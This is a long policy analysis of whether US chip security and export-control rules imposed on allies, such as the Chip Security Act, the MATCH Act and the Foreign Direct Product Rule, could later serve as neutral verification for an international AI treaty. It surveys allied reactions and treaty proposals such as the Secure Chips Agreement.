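# Could chip security rules imposed on American allies later serve as neutral treaty verification?

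## Chip security rules, American export law and treaty verification

A chip security rule legally requires a technical or physical mechanism to cover each exported AI chip and show whether anyone has diverted it. In December 2026 the United States Congress was preparing to pass such a rule, along with a separate bill that would apply American export law to allies that do not match American controls on chipmaking machines. Researchers have been working out how governments that distrust each other might check compliance with a future AI treaty. Many of their proposals rely on the same chips, and some on similar mechanisms.

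If American allies adopt chip security rules because Washington has threatened them, could China, India or the United Arab Emirates later accept those rules as neutral verification of an AI treaty, or would they see them as an American instrument operated by allies? Verification is neutral here if a government can rely on its results without having to trust the United States.

### AI chips and the countries that control their supply

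An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres to train and then run AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, treats the use of thousands of chips for several months as the scale that international rules would need to cover. Projects of that size are hard to conceal. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports that the computing power behind the most capable models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It adds that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical things that inspectors can count and governments can withhold.

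Very few countries can produce the most advanced chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading chips but leave the manufacturing to others. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, by the board's estimate. South Korean firms supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, and on Tokyo Electron of Japan for other essential equipment.

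Export-control specialists use the term "chokepoint" for a step that nobody else can perform. Several countries hold one, so the United States cannot control the supply alone. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from a Washington think tank, quotes an American official who acknowledged to Reuters in 2022 that the American controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Most governments hold no chokepoint, and they would receive a chip security rule as a condition of sale without having helped to write it.

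### Export licences and the Foreign Direct Product Rule

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The United States requires licences for items on a control list, and also for certain buyers, certain end uses and certain services provided by Americans. A licence requirement can amount to a ban. According to CSIS, American officials generally started from "a presumption of denial" when a company applied to sell controlled chips to China. By December 2026, however, Washington was allowing some sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip case by case.

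Most countries' export rules cover goods that leave their own territory. An extraterritorial control is a national export rule that also covers goods made and sold in other countries. The most relevant American one is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. The rule could cover, for example, a lithography machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands for a customer in China.

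1. American officials look for an American input. The machine may never have touched American soil, but its electronics contain chips that some factory made with American equipment. Since December 2024 any amount of American-origin circuitry has been enough to bring chipmaking equipment under the rule. The definition of American origin includes chips that came off American machines, which, as CSIS observed, takes in effectively every chip on earth.
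2. On the strength of that input, the United States claims jurisdiction over the whole machine, wherever it stands.
3. The United States then requires a licence. ASML must ask the Commerce Department in Washington for permission, whatever the Dutch government has decided. If ASML ships without it, the company breaks American law and risks penalties there.

Washington can exempt a whole country from the rule's last step, which makes the rule useful in bargaining. The 2024 expansion restricted South Korean memory and chipmaking equipment even when sold from South Korea, but the country could be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls.

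American allies have no meaningful counterpart to the rule. The Netherlands cannot control exports from American factories the way the United States can control exports from Dutch ones, so the two do not bargain over export controls as legal equals. China has been catching up faster than the allies have. It has passed at least five economic security laws since 2020 and can now apply some of its export controls extraterritorially.

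### What a chip security rule asks for

An export licence determines whether a given buyer may receive a chip, but it does little to stop that buyer from reselling the chip later. Chip security rules address this gap by tracking the chip after the sale.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the Michigan congressman offered to the House of Representatives in June, defined a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include periodic audits at the customer's data centre. A periodic statement by an American company that it still controls all its chips and can account for them would also qualify, as would a location check, which bounds a chip's distance from a known server by timing its signed reply. The text would not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, and it would not mandate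 physical changes to the hardware for location checks. A foreign buyer who fears remote shutdown has some reason to care about those limits, though they leave the department's other powers untouched.

According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia acted ahead of the law by announcing at the end of November that it would require some foreign customers that rent out AI computing power to adopt software that can track processors for American government audits.

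### Detecting smuggling and verifying a treaty

Treaty verification lets the parties to an agreement check that "all parties follow agreed-on rules", as Baker and colleagues put it. Its largest difference from a chip security rule is that it covers every party. If two data centres, one in Malaysia and one in Texas, were full of identical chips, Huizenga's text would make the Commerce Department require a mechanism for the Malaysian chips that could show whether anyone had moved them to a forbidden country. The text would not direct the department to require anything of the chips in Texas. A treaty that limited large AI projects would do little for China or Malaysia unless inspectors could check both data centres.

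The amendment would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, without requiring it to share that record with any other government. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, told a hearing that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". This is normal for an anti-smuggling rule, since customs services do not normally publish their files, but parties to a treaty need to see the evidence themselves or leave it with a body they all trust.

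The same text would let the Secretary of Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by party in light of American foreign policy objectives, and add any country to the list of forbidden destinations. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, on grounds that include American competitiveness, after consulting other departments and notifying Congress. A treaty party would want protection against that kind of discretion and against tampering with the equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded that rivals would need multilateral audits of hardware and software before they could be confident that no one had hidden a backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action that a verification mechanism makes possible. Both proposals point towards joint control, in which no single state can change the mechanism, read its results alone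 or exempt itself.

Finally, enforcing export rules and verifying a treaty require different information. Baker and colleagues divide treaty verification into four jobs: confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as their developer claims, confirming that those models have the required properties, accounting for the use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. Knowing where exported chips are would help with the last job but contribute little to the others, because a chip in a location its licence allows could still be used to train a model that a treaty forbids.

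### Coerced and negotiated harmonization

Harmonization means that states adopt matching rules. It is coerced when they do so because a stronger state threatens to penalize them if they don't, and negotiated when they do so after bargaining in which each could refuse without punishment. These are two ends of a scale, and a fair way to place a case on it is to ask what happens to a state that refuses.

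The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of countries coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, is closer to a negotiated regime than an imposed one. Every participant, including Russia, must consent before an item is added to the control list, and an addition can take up to three years. In the founding document, participants promise that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". A third state would want the same promise from a neutral verification regime. The promise is also one reason Washington worked around Wassenaar, since the American chip controls are aimed at China.

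The pending MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking machines, is at the coerced end of the range. In *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) wrote that the bill would force allies to tighten their controls or face unilateral American restrictions. The newspaper has an interest in describing the bill this way, but Faisal's account, in which partners have 150 days to align, is consistent with Ma's.

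Most of what Washington does falls somewhere between these two. The exemption it offered South Korea was both a reward for adopting a rule and relief from a restriction that Washington had just imposed. The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls in 2023 after a reported deal with the United States, but each acted under its own law and chose weaker controls than the American ones, which suggests that both had some room to refuse. Washington can also offer side payments, which are benefits that one state gives another in return for agreement. The Senate's version of the chip security bill, for example, raises the prospect of "streamlined and larger shipments" of computing hardware to foreign partners.

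Whether that last offer is a gift or a threat depends on the starting point. A buyer that already faces American limits gains from it, but one that thinks those limits were never justified will see Washington demanding something in return for giving back what it took away. Two governments could therefore place the same bargain at different points on the scale without either making a factual mistake.

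### Legitimacy and the three kinds of third state

Political theorists distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. A rule or body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to be followed, and sociological legitimacy if those it affects believe it has that right. A body can have either kind without the other, since governments might trust an inspectorate that one member secretly controls or distrust one that is fair. A treaty needs sociological legitimacy to attract signatures, because a government that does not believe the inspectors is unlikely to restrain its own AI programme on their word. Normative legitimacy affects whether that belief is deserved, and probably whether it would survive the first serious dispute.

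A company's compliance with chip security rules is weak evidence that its government would accept the tracking data in a treaty dispute. A cloud company in Riyadh, for example, may accept any tracking condition because it needs the chips, even if the Saudi government would reject the data.

Third states are those other than the United States and the allies that adopted the rules, and their reasons for trust or suspicion differ. China is the obvious rival among them. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that it objected to the American bills in July. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) uses China's usual phrase for extraterritorial control, "long-arm jurisdiction", in its title. State media reliably show the official line but are a poor guide to what Chinese negotiators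 would settle for. China now has extraterritorial controls of its own, so it more plausibly objects to American control than to extraterritorial controls in general.

A non-aligned state such as India or Brazil has less cause to reject a rule just because Washington wrote it. Its government might ask instead whether the rule binds powerful states as well as weak ones, and whether accepting it means joining a bloc. A chip buyer such as the United Arab Emirates is likely to care most about how many chips arrive, how soon, and who can see what its data centres contain. These categories overlap, since India also buys chips and China still does. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in one recent quarter from less advanced products, according to Faisal.

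### What is still hypothetical

No allied government is known to have adopted a chip security rule under American threat. The threat in the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. The separate chip security bill would directly bind exporters and foreign holders of American-controlled chips, and would not order any ally to legislate. Chip security rules would be imposed on allies only if Washington used the same pressure to obtain them, or if allies copied the American rule to avoid losing access to chips. Congress had enacted neither bill by early December 2026 and could still change the wording of both. No treaty in force limits the training or use of powerful AI, so no third state has yet had to decide whose verification it would accept.

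The United States is already putting pressure on its allies. The Foreign Direct Product Rule is law, and Washington has offered exemptions from it in return for matching controls. The Dutch government has called the reach of the new bill unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

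## What Washington has asked of its allies and how they have answered

So far Washington has pressed its allies mainly over chipmaking machines and has sought to track AI chips through its own exporters. These efforts have run in parallel since 2025. A chip security rule imposed on allies would combine them, so their records give some idea of how such a rule might come about and how allies might respond.

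### The 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 the United States restricted American sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, which left Dutch and Japanese companies free to take over some of the business that American companies lost. Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They did not publish its terms, so outsiders can only infer them from what the Netherlands and Japan did next.

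In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that ASML would need licences to export its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. These are a generation behind the extreme ultraviolet models, which China already could not buy. Her letter cited Dutch and international security and named neither China nor ASML. The requirement took effect in September. In July Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and its trade minister said the rule was not aimed at any one country.

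Neither government faced a published penalty for refusing, and each kept deciding its own licences, so the episode was closer to a negotiated agreement than most of what followed. But Washington had used the Foreign Direct Product Rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2020, and both governments knew it could use the rule again. The terms of the understanding are secret, so a third state cannot tell how much that knowledge influenced them.

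In October 2023 the Commerce Department went further, claiming jurisdiction over two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when a customer wanted them for advanced chip production in China. It exempted exports from any country that had put the machines on its own control list. The Dutch government listed both models in September 2024, and ASML went back to applying for its licences in The Hague. The Dutch government formally made the decision, but if it had refused, Washington would have continued to license the machines itself. This second round was therefore much closer to coercion than the first.

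### The exemptions of December 2024

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials had warned allies of the harshest trade restrictions available if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. On 2 December the Commerce Department extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to a wide range of chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Malaysia or Singapore.

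The exemption gave a government a reason to regulate its own toolmakers before Washington did. The Netherlands kept its own licensing system and announced in January 2025 that it would extend it to more measuring and inspection equipment. Many of the 33 countries on the list have no important toolmakers, so matching controls cannot have been the only criterion, and political trust probably counted too.

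The same rule put allies in different positions. The Dutch and Japanese governments stood to lose something if they later relaxed their controls, but they had helped shape the arrangement through two years of talks. South Korea faced the restriction before it was offered an exemption, so its position was closer to coercion.

### The AI Action Plan and the Pax Silica declaration

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan is a policy statement with no legal force of its own. It covers chip tracking and allied alignment in separate recommendations.

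The plan tells the Commerce Department and White House offices to work with industry on using location verification features in advanced AI chips to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern. It recommends encouraging allies to follow American export controls and not to "backfill", or sell China what American companies no longer may. If allies do backfill, it recommends pressing them to comply by using the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs, which are import duties that punish a country for its dealings with a third party. The plan also favours agreements among groups of like-minded countries, so that Washington need not rely only on multilateral treaty bodies.

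The plan contains no threat against allies that fail to require location checks. Its threat applies to American export controls in general, however, and location checks could become one of those controls if Congress or the Commerce Department made them a condition of export. Washington might then see an ally that allowed untracked chips to be resold as a backfiller. This is the most direct way the United States could use existing policy to coerce allies into adopting a chip security rule, but no administration is known to have done so.

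The Pax Silica declaration of 12 December 2025 is a gentler measure, a non-binding statement drawn up under American leadership on securing the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the first signatories, and the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The signatories speak in general terms of protecting sensitive technology from countries of concern, but do not mention location checks or any other chip security rule. Governments faced no stated penalty for declining to sign, which makes the declaration a negotiated measure rather than an imposed one. Signing also required very little of them, so the signatures of the Emirates and India, both third states, are weak evidence that either would accept American tracking of its chips.

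### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would set a timetable for the bargain behind the earlier exemptions. The draft of 27 March 2026 gives the Commerce and State departments, in coordination with the departments of defence and energy, the following tasks.

| Time after enactment | What the two departments must do |
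|---|---|
| At once | Ask the government of every "allied supplier country" to adopt matching controls |
| 60 days | Send Congress a list of the equipment and the chip plants that the controls should cover |
| 90 days | Tell Congress which countries have not acted, and assess incentives that might persuade them |
| 150 days | Certify that all the countries have acted, or send Congress a list of those that have not |
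| Up to 240 days | Meet the same deadline, if they have used the one permitted extension |

If any country is still on the list at the end, officials must extend American jurisdiction to the covered equipment and components exported from that country. They may do this directly or by restricting the use of essential parts that already fall under American law. They must also prohibit exports from that country to the listed Chinese plants and refuse licences for servicing the machines at those plants.

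The extension can last up to 90 days and is available only once. The secretaries of defence and energy must agree to it, and officials must certify that one or more of the governments concerned are taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones, for which good-faith talks would not be enough.

Under the draft, if an ally complies after the deadline, officials "may" lift the American controls but do not have to. If the ally later materially weakens its own rules, officials "shall" put the controls back within 60 days of finding that it has done so. This would leave the next Dutch government little freedom to change what the current one had agreed to. The Act would expire after five years.

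The matching controls would require an ally to deny all exports of covered equipment to China, except to existing plants that foreign companies own and run there, such as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an. The draft covers every deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machine, whatever its performance, whereas Dutch controls have depended on the machine's precision. The draft accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", so an ally could choose its own legal form as long as the result was no weaker.

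The text defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes covered equipment and is not a country of concern. A non-aligned state with a factory for specialized components could fall into this category even if it had never joined an alliance with the United States.

The March draft is the most coercive measure in this record, judged by what happens to a state that refuses. A government that declines to restrict its toolmakers would not save their sales, because Washington would apply the restriction anyway. By complying, the government would keep only the authority to administer the restriction itself. The 150 days of diplomacy and the reference to incentives soften this somewhat, since a generous offer could still make an agreement worth having, but an ally would be negotiating over what it received in return for a restriction it could no longer prevent.

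The MATCH Act concerns only chipmaking tools, so an ally could comply fully without having any chip security rule. The Act is still relevant because, if Congress is willing to set a deadline for allied controls on lithography machines, it could set a similar one for controls on chips.

### How the allies answered

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June 2026, arguing that a sovereign country decides for itself what its companies may export, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made the same argument in Beijing on 25 November. A week later the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", People's Daily Online reported.

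A Dutch source also supports the Chinese state media account of the Dutch position. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, describes the same objection and reports that Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, had promised to do everything in their power to get the proposal scrapped. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

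Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands when EU trade ministers met on 30 November. Several ministers raised the bill with the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who had joined by video. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He said European controls were effective and did not leak, and offered closer coordination with Washington "through dialogue and on an equal footing".

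Šefčovič objected more to how Washington proposed to obtain the controls than to controlling exports to China. If the Americans dropped the deadline and negotiated, the EU might accept part of the substance. A negotiated rule would have a better claim to be European than one adopted to meet the deadline.

Economic interests complicate this reading, because governments seldom separate a principle from the interests of an industry that employs their voters. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in ASML sales was at risk, and Chinese customers account for about a fifth of the company's revenue. Two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German, and Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European high-tech companies disproportionately. Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, called the bill "disastrous for ASML, and therefore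 also for the Dutch economy".

A chip security rule would be a clearer test of whether European governments object on principle. Europe has no company that sells AI chips on Nvidia's scale, so it would lose few exports if every chip had to report its location. Its complaint about sovereignty would remain almost the same, since European data centres would have to satisfy a foreign government about their hardware. If European governments accepted such a rule quietly, it would suggest that concern for ASML's sales drove much of their opposition in 2026. Strong objections would suggest that they meant what they said about jurisdiction, which they had already disputed with Washington in 1982 over the Siberian gas pipeline.

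Japan has comparable interests. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as companies that the MATCH Act could affect. The Japanese government's position is harder to establish, and the public protests of November and December came from Europe. Tokyo may have preferred to argue in private, or it may have expected the Dutch to lead the opposition. Its silence would be poor evidence of consent, and an outside government would struggle to judge whether Japan had agreed freely.

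### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before the AI Action Plan took up location verification.

Under the amendment that Huizenga offered in June 2026, the Commerce Department would start assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. The rule would then apply to data-centre chips that are exported or change hands abroad, but not to consumer products.

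The amendment permits audits, company attestations, location checks and any other method that the Secretary of Commerce finds can demonstrate with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Because Congress would leave the choice to the Secretary, the rule could be a fairly ordinary auditing requirement or a worldwide system of automated checks. Foreign governments would not know which until Commerce had written it.

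Attestation is easiest for American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, which can vouch for their own chips if they show that they keep continuous and secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of the hardware. The text also admits other entities that the Secretary considers reliable, but it spells out conditions only for American companies and states no advantage for companies based in allied countries. Suppose Microsoft and a Dutch cloud company both run data centres near Amsterdam with the same Nvidia chips. Microsoft could vouch for its chips by meeting the stated conditions. The Dutch company would first have to persuade the Secretary that it is reliable, or else accept audits or location checks.

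The amendment requires a "trusted landmark server" to send the timed challenge for location checks, but does not specify who must trust the server or who may run it. For an anti-smuggling rule, only the United States needs to trust it. A Chinese or Indian treaty official would probably question the word "trusted" first, because whoever runs the servers and reads the replies can see where other countries' chips are before anyone else can.

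The department could demand information for its record of chips abroad from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, overseeing or physically guarding the chips. The final rule could also require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be or when there are signs of tampering. All this information would go to one national agency. The amendment does not name allied governments among the groups the department must consult.

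The one concession to foreign law is a requirement that the proposed regulations explain how the rule applies in countries whose data protection or data localization laws restrict what companies may send abroad, and provide flexibility where those laws require it. A European regulator could use that clause to press for local storage or limits on the data that leaves the country. Commerce would still decide, under its power to vary the requirements by region.

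The text exempts two groups from the mechanism requirements: chips inside the United States and companies that only manufacture chips designed by others. The duty would therefore fall on Nvidia and not on TSMC. But the power to demand information for the record extends to people involved in manufacture, so TSMC might have to answer questions about chips it had no duty to secure.

The clause on kill switches is weaker than a ban, because it limits only what this section directs the Secretary to require. The Act would not give a later Secretary the authority to make remote shutdown a condition of an export licence, but it would not clearly forbid the attempt either. A foreign buyer who wants a guarantee against remote shutdown would need different wording.

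Critics in the United States have called the requirements both too demanding and too lax. The Semiconductor Industry Association described the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, but never in writing, that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, objected that the bill was too lax because it asks only for "periodic" audits. Rehman argued that inspectors should arrive at random or at short notice, since a smuggler who knows the date can prepare. The objection is sound, although Commerce could require surprise visits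 in its regulations.

Rehman was reading the version that a House committee approved in March, which would have required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's later text requires verification only to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations. The change gives the department more room to settle for a modest rule, which makes it harder for allies to know what they would be joining.

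The Act is hard to place on the scale from coerced to negotiated harmonization because it does not call for other states to harmonize anything. An allied government could leave its own laws unchanged, but its companies would still have to meet the American conditions or go without the chips. However, the department's report may recommend looser export controls for countries whose chips carry approved mechanisms, so an ally might copy the American rule to secure a larger supply.

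### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 on 26 March and the MATCH Act by 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative group that campaigned for both. A bill approved in committee must still pass the full House.

Supporters then tried to attach the two bills, together with the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China, to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence law every year, so adding measures to it can help them pass when they might fail alone. In July the three were due to enter the Senate version through a manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by the senators in charge of the bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill that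 week over its cost and the war with Iran, not over the chip measures.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had come only as far as the Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares these two versions. Huizenga had offered his chip security text as an amendment to the House bill, but the House may not have adopted it. In August three conservative groups wrote to House leaders asking them to join the Senate in supporting the measures, which suggests that the House bill did not contain them. Neither chamber is known to have passed any version of the Chip Security Act or the MATCH Act.

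The White House and the technology industry opposed all three measures at the time, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). So the "Washington" that foreign governments accuse of coercion has been divided over the bills. The division offers allies limited comfort, since an administration that opposes a deadline must still enforce it once it becomes law.

The measures regained momentum in the autumn. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted in November that the controversy around Nvidia would help them. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. By then, negotiators had softened one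 part of the MATCH Act to require ASML and others to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning the work outright. This helped the companies a little, but Washington would still make decisions that the Dutch claim the right to make.

Five days later, however, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might drop out of the defence bill unless Congress amended it in time, according to IO+. Congress could then return to it in 2027. Gallego still expected enough support for further restrictions on exports to China, so a delay would give the allies another chance to bargain but would not remove the threat.

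### Whether any ally has a chip security rule of its own

No American ally is known to require a mechanism that would reveal where an AI chip goes after export. The Dutch and Japanese controls that grew out of the 2023 understanding apply instead to chipmaking machines, and they work through licences granted before export.

The nearest foreign example is Malaysia, an American trading partner but not a treaty ally. Its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked the country to monitor shipments of Nvidia chips. In July, shortly after reports that the United States was drafting restrictions on AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced American AI chips.

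The Malaysian measure is an export licence and does not require companies to install anything that tracks the chip. Even so, it shows how a government might adopt a chip security rule without an American law ordering it to. Malaysia acted under its own statute and had its own reasons to avoid a reputation as a smuggling route, but it also risked losing access to the hardware its data centres needed. The measure falls somewhere in the middle of the scale, and the Malaysian government and a suspicious neighbour could reasonably disagree about where.

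## The view that export-control rules can grow into treaty verification

Malaysia's permit requirement helps enforce US export controls and was not meant to support a treaty. Some researchers still expect such measures to become the first parts of a verification system that rivals could share. They care less about who builds the first version than about having a working one when governments start to negotiate.

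### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gave the most detailed account of how export controls could grow into treaty verification. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may send nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check those safeguards. A new International AI Agency would do similar work, and members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with its safeguards.

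The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough to start the agreement, because the companies that control the chokepoints are based there. Belfield expects these governments to join because they share American worries about China and value their ties with Washington. They also wouldn't want a "compute haven", a country with lax rules and plenty of chips, to undercut their own AI regulation. The agreement would then develop in four phases.

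1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Auditors check random samples.
3. Members require security features in the chips themselves. These could include location checks, limits on linking chips into large clusters, and a lock that prevents a big training run from starting until several parties approve it.
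4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that stay outside the International AI Agency.

Officials who enforce American export controls already want much of what the early phases would provide, and the registry resembles the record of chips abroad in Huizenga's amendment. The agreement would go further because its members would have to track their own chips and follow the agency's safeguards at home, so it would cover data centres in Texas as well as in Malaysia.

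Outside states would join because accepting the safeguards would let them buy chips. A state that refused at first could join later. It could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, since new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. Belfield admits that the arrangement could seem to divide states unfairly into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those denied it, and that buyers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

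Belfield thought the agency would probably begin without China because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Under the agreement, China could still regain access to advanced chips by proving compliance. A published standard applied by an international agency would be better for Beijing than Washington's case-by-case approval of H200 sales, as long as Washington could not overrule the agency.

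### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, also started from the allies' hold over chip supply but described in more detail what other states would receive. Members would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules, partly through export controls. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states willing to accept all three commitments could join. Those states might receive subsidized access to AI models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wanted the recipients to help design these benefits from the start, which would give Brazil or India a better reason to join than an anti-smuggling rule does.

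At first the group could look much like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. As the members came to depend on one another, they might want procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". O'Keefe thus describes how American leadership could give way to something closer to joint control. But influential members would also use intelligence work, diplomacy and law enforcement beyond their own borders to correct other members' lapses, so the United States would keep some of the extraterritorial power that makes third states suspicious.

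### Checks that could start within a year

Belfield thought institutions on this scale could take years or decades to build. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks that could be running in about a year. Of the ten they chose, six establish where a chip is, two establish who bought it, and two establish how the buyer uses it. In one check, the Commerce Department would pick a chip at random by its serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled it abroad would struggle to get it back in time.

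Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement "provides an opportunity to test the mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements". Smuggling cases have already provided some of these tests. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and showed inspectors dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as a local law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors who have learned to check that a server works before trusting its label would be better prepared for a government that cheats on a treaty.

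A treaty body could take over these procedures more easily than it could take over the institutions that run them. In Avellar and Grunewald's design, the Commerce Department keeps the registry and accredits outside auditors, while chip companies such as Nvidia or AMD set up the landmark servers. A Chinese company is unlikely to hand a chip to the American embassy at two days' notice, but it might hand one to an international inspectorate if Beijing had agreed to the procedure and American companies had to do the same.

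The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, an essay by Kit Conklin of the risk-analysis company Exiger, makes the narrower case that the Act would give allies "a replicable model". Conklin wants Washington to help partners and transshipment countries build their own tracking systems, which would give more countries the equipment and expertise. But his stated aim is for a coalition of democracies to "expand Western AI dominance", and the essay does not discuss a treaty. If ten allies copied the American system for that purpose, China would have little reason to consider their systems more neutral than the original.

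### The argument and its premises

Together these proposals support an argument with four premises:

1. A treaty needs mechanisms that companies have already installed in chips and data centres.
2. Only export control now pays for those mechanisms.
3. A few allied countries control the supply of advanced chips, but only for a limited time.
4. Governments can share control of the mechanisms later.

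If all four are true, governments should use export control to get the mechanisms installed and negotiate over who controls them afterwards. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, makes nearly all of this case. It presents export enforcement as an early use for security features in chips and international agreements as a later one. It says that once governments have mandated the features, "they need not be used immediately".

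Installing on-chip features early matters because new chips take years to design and longer to displace the old ones. But a treaty signed before those features were in place could still use other verification methods. Baker and colleagues describe monitoring devices that technicians could attach to chips already in use, as well as staff interviews and whistleblower programmes that require no new hardware. A determined state could probably evade the attached devices until engineers had developed them much further.

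Cost is a weaker reason for relying on export control. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost under $1 million for software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from another American think tank, agrees that companies are unlikely to develop more ambitious mechanisms on their own. It proposes an open research programme of about $30 million over three years, so that outsiders could examine the design. Many governments could afford that, but they lack Washington's power to make Nvidia choose between installing the mechanism and losing foreign sales.

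Washington may not use that power consistently. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from the Rhodium Group, American controls could move towards transactional deals with China or stricter enforcement, but something in between is more likely. If Washington bargained the controls away, it would have less reason to build systems for enforcing them.

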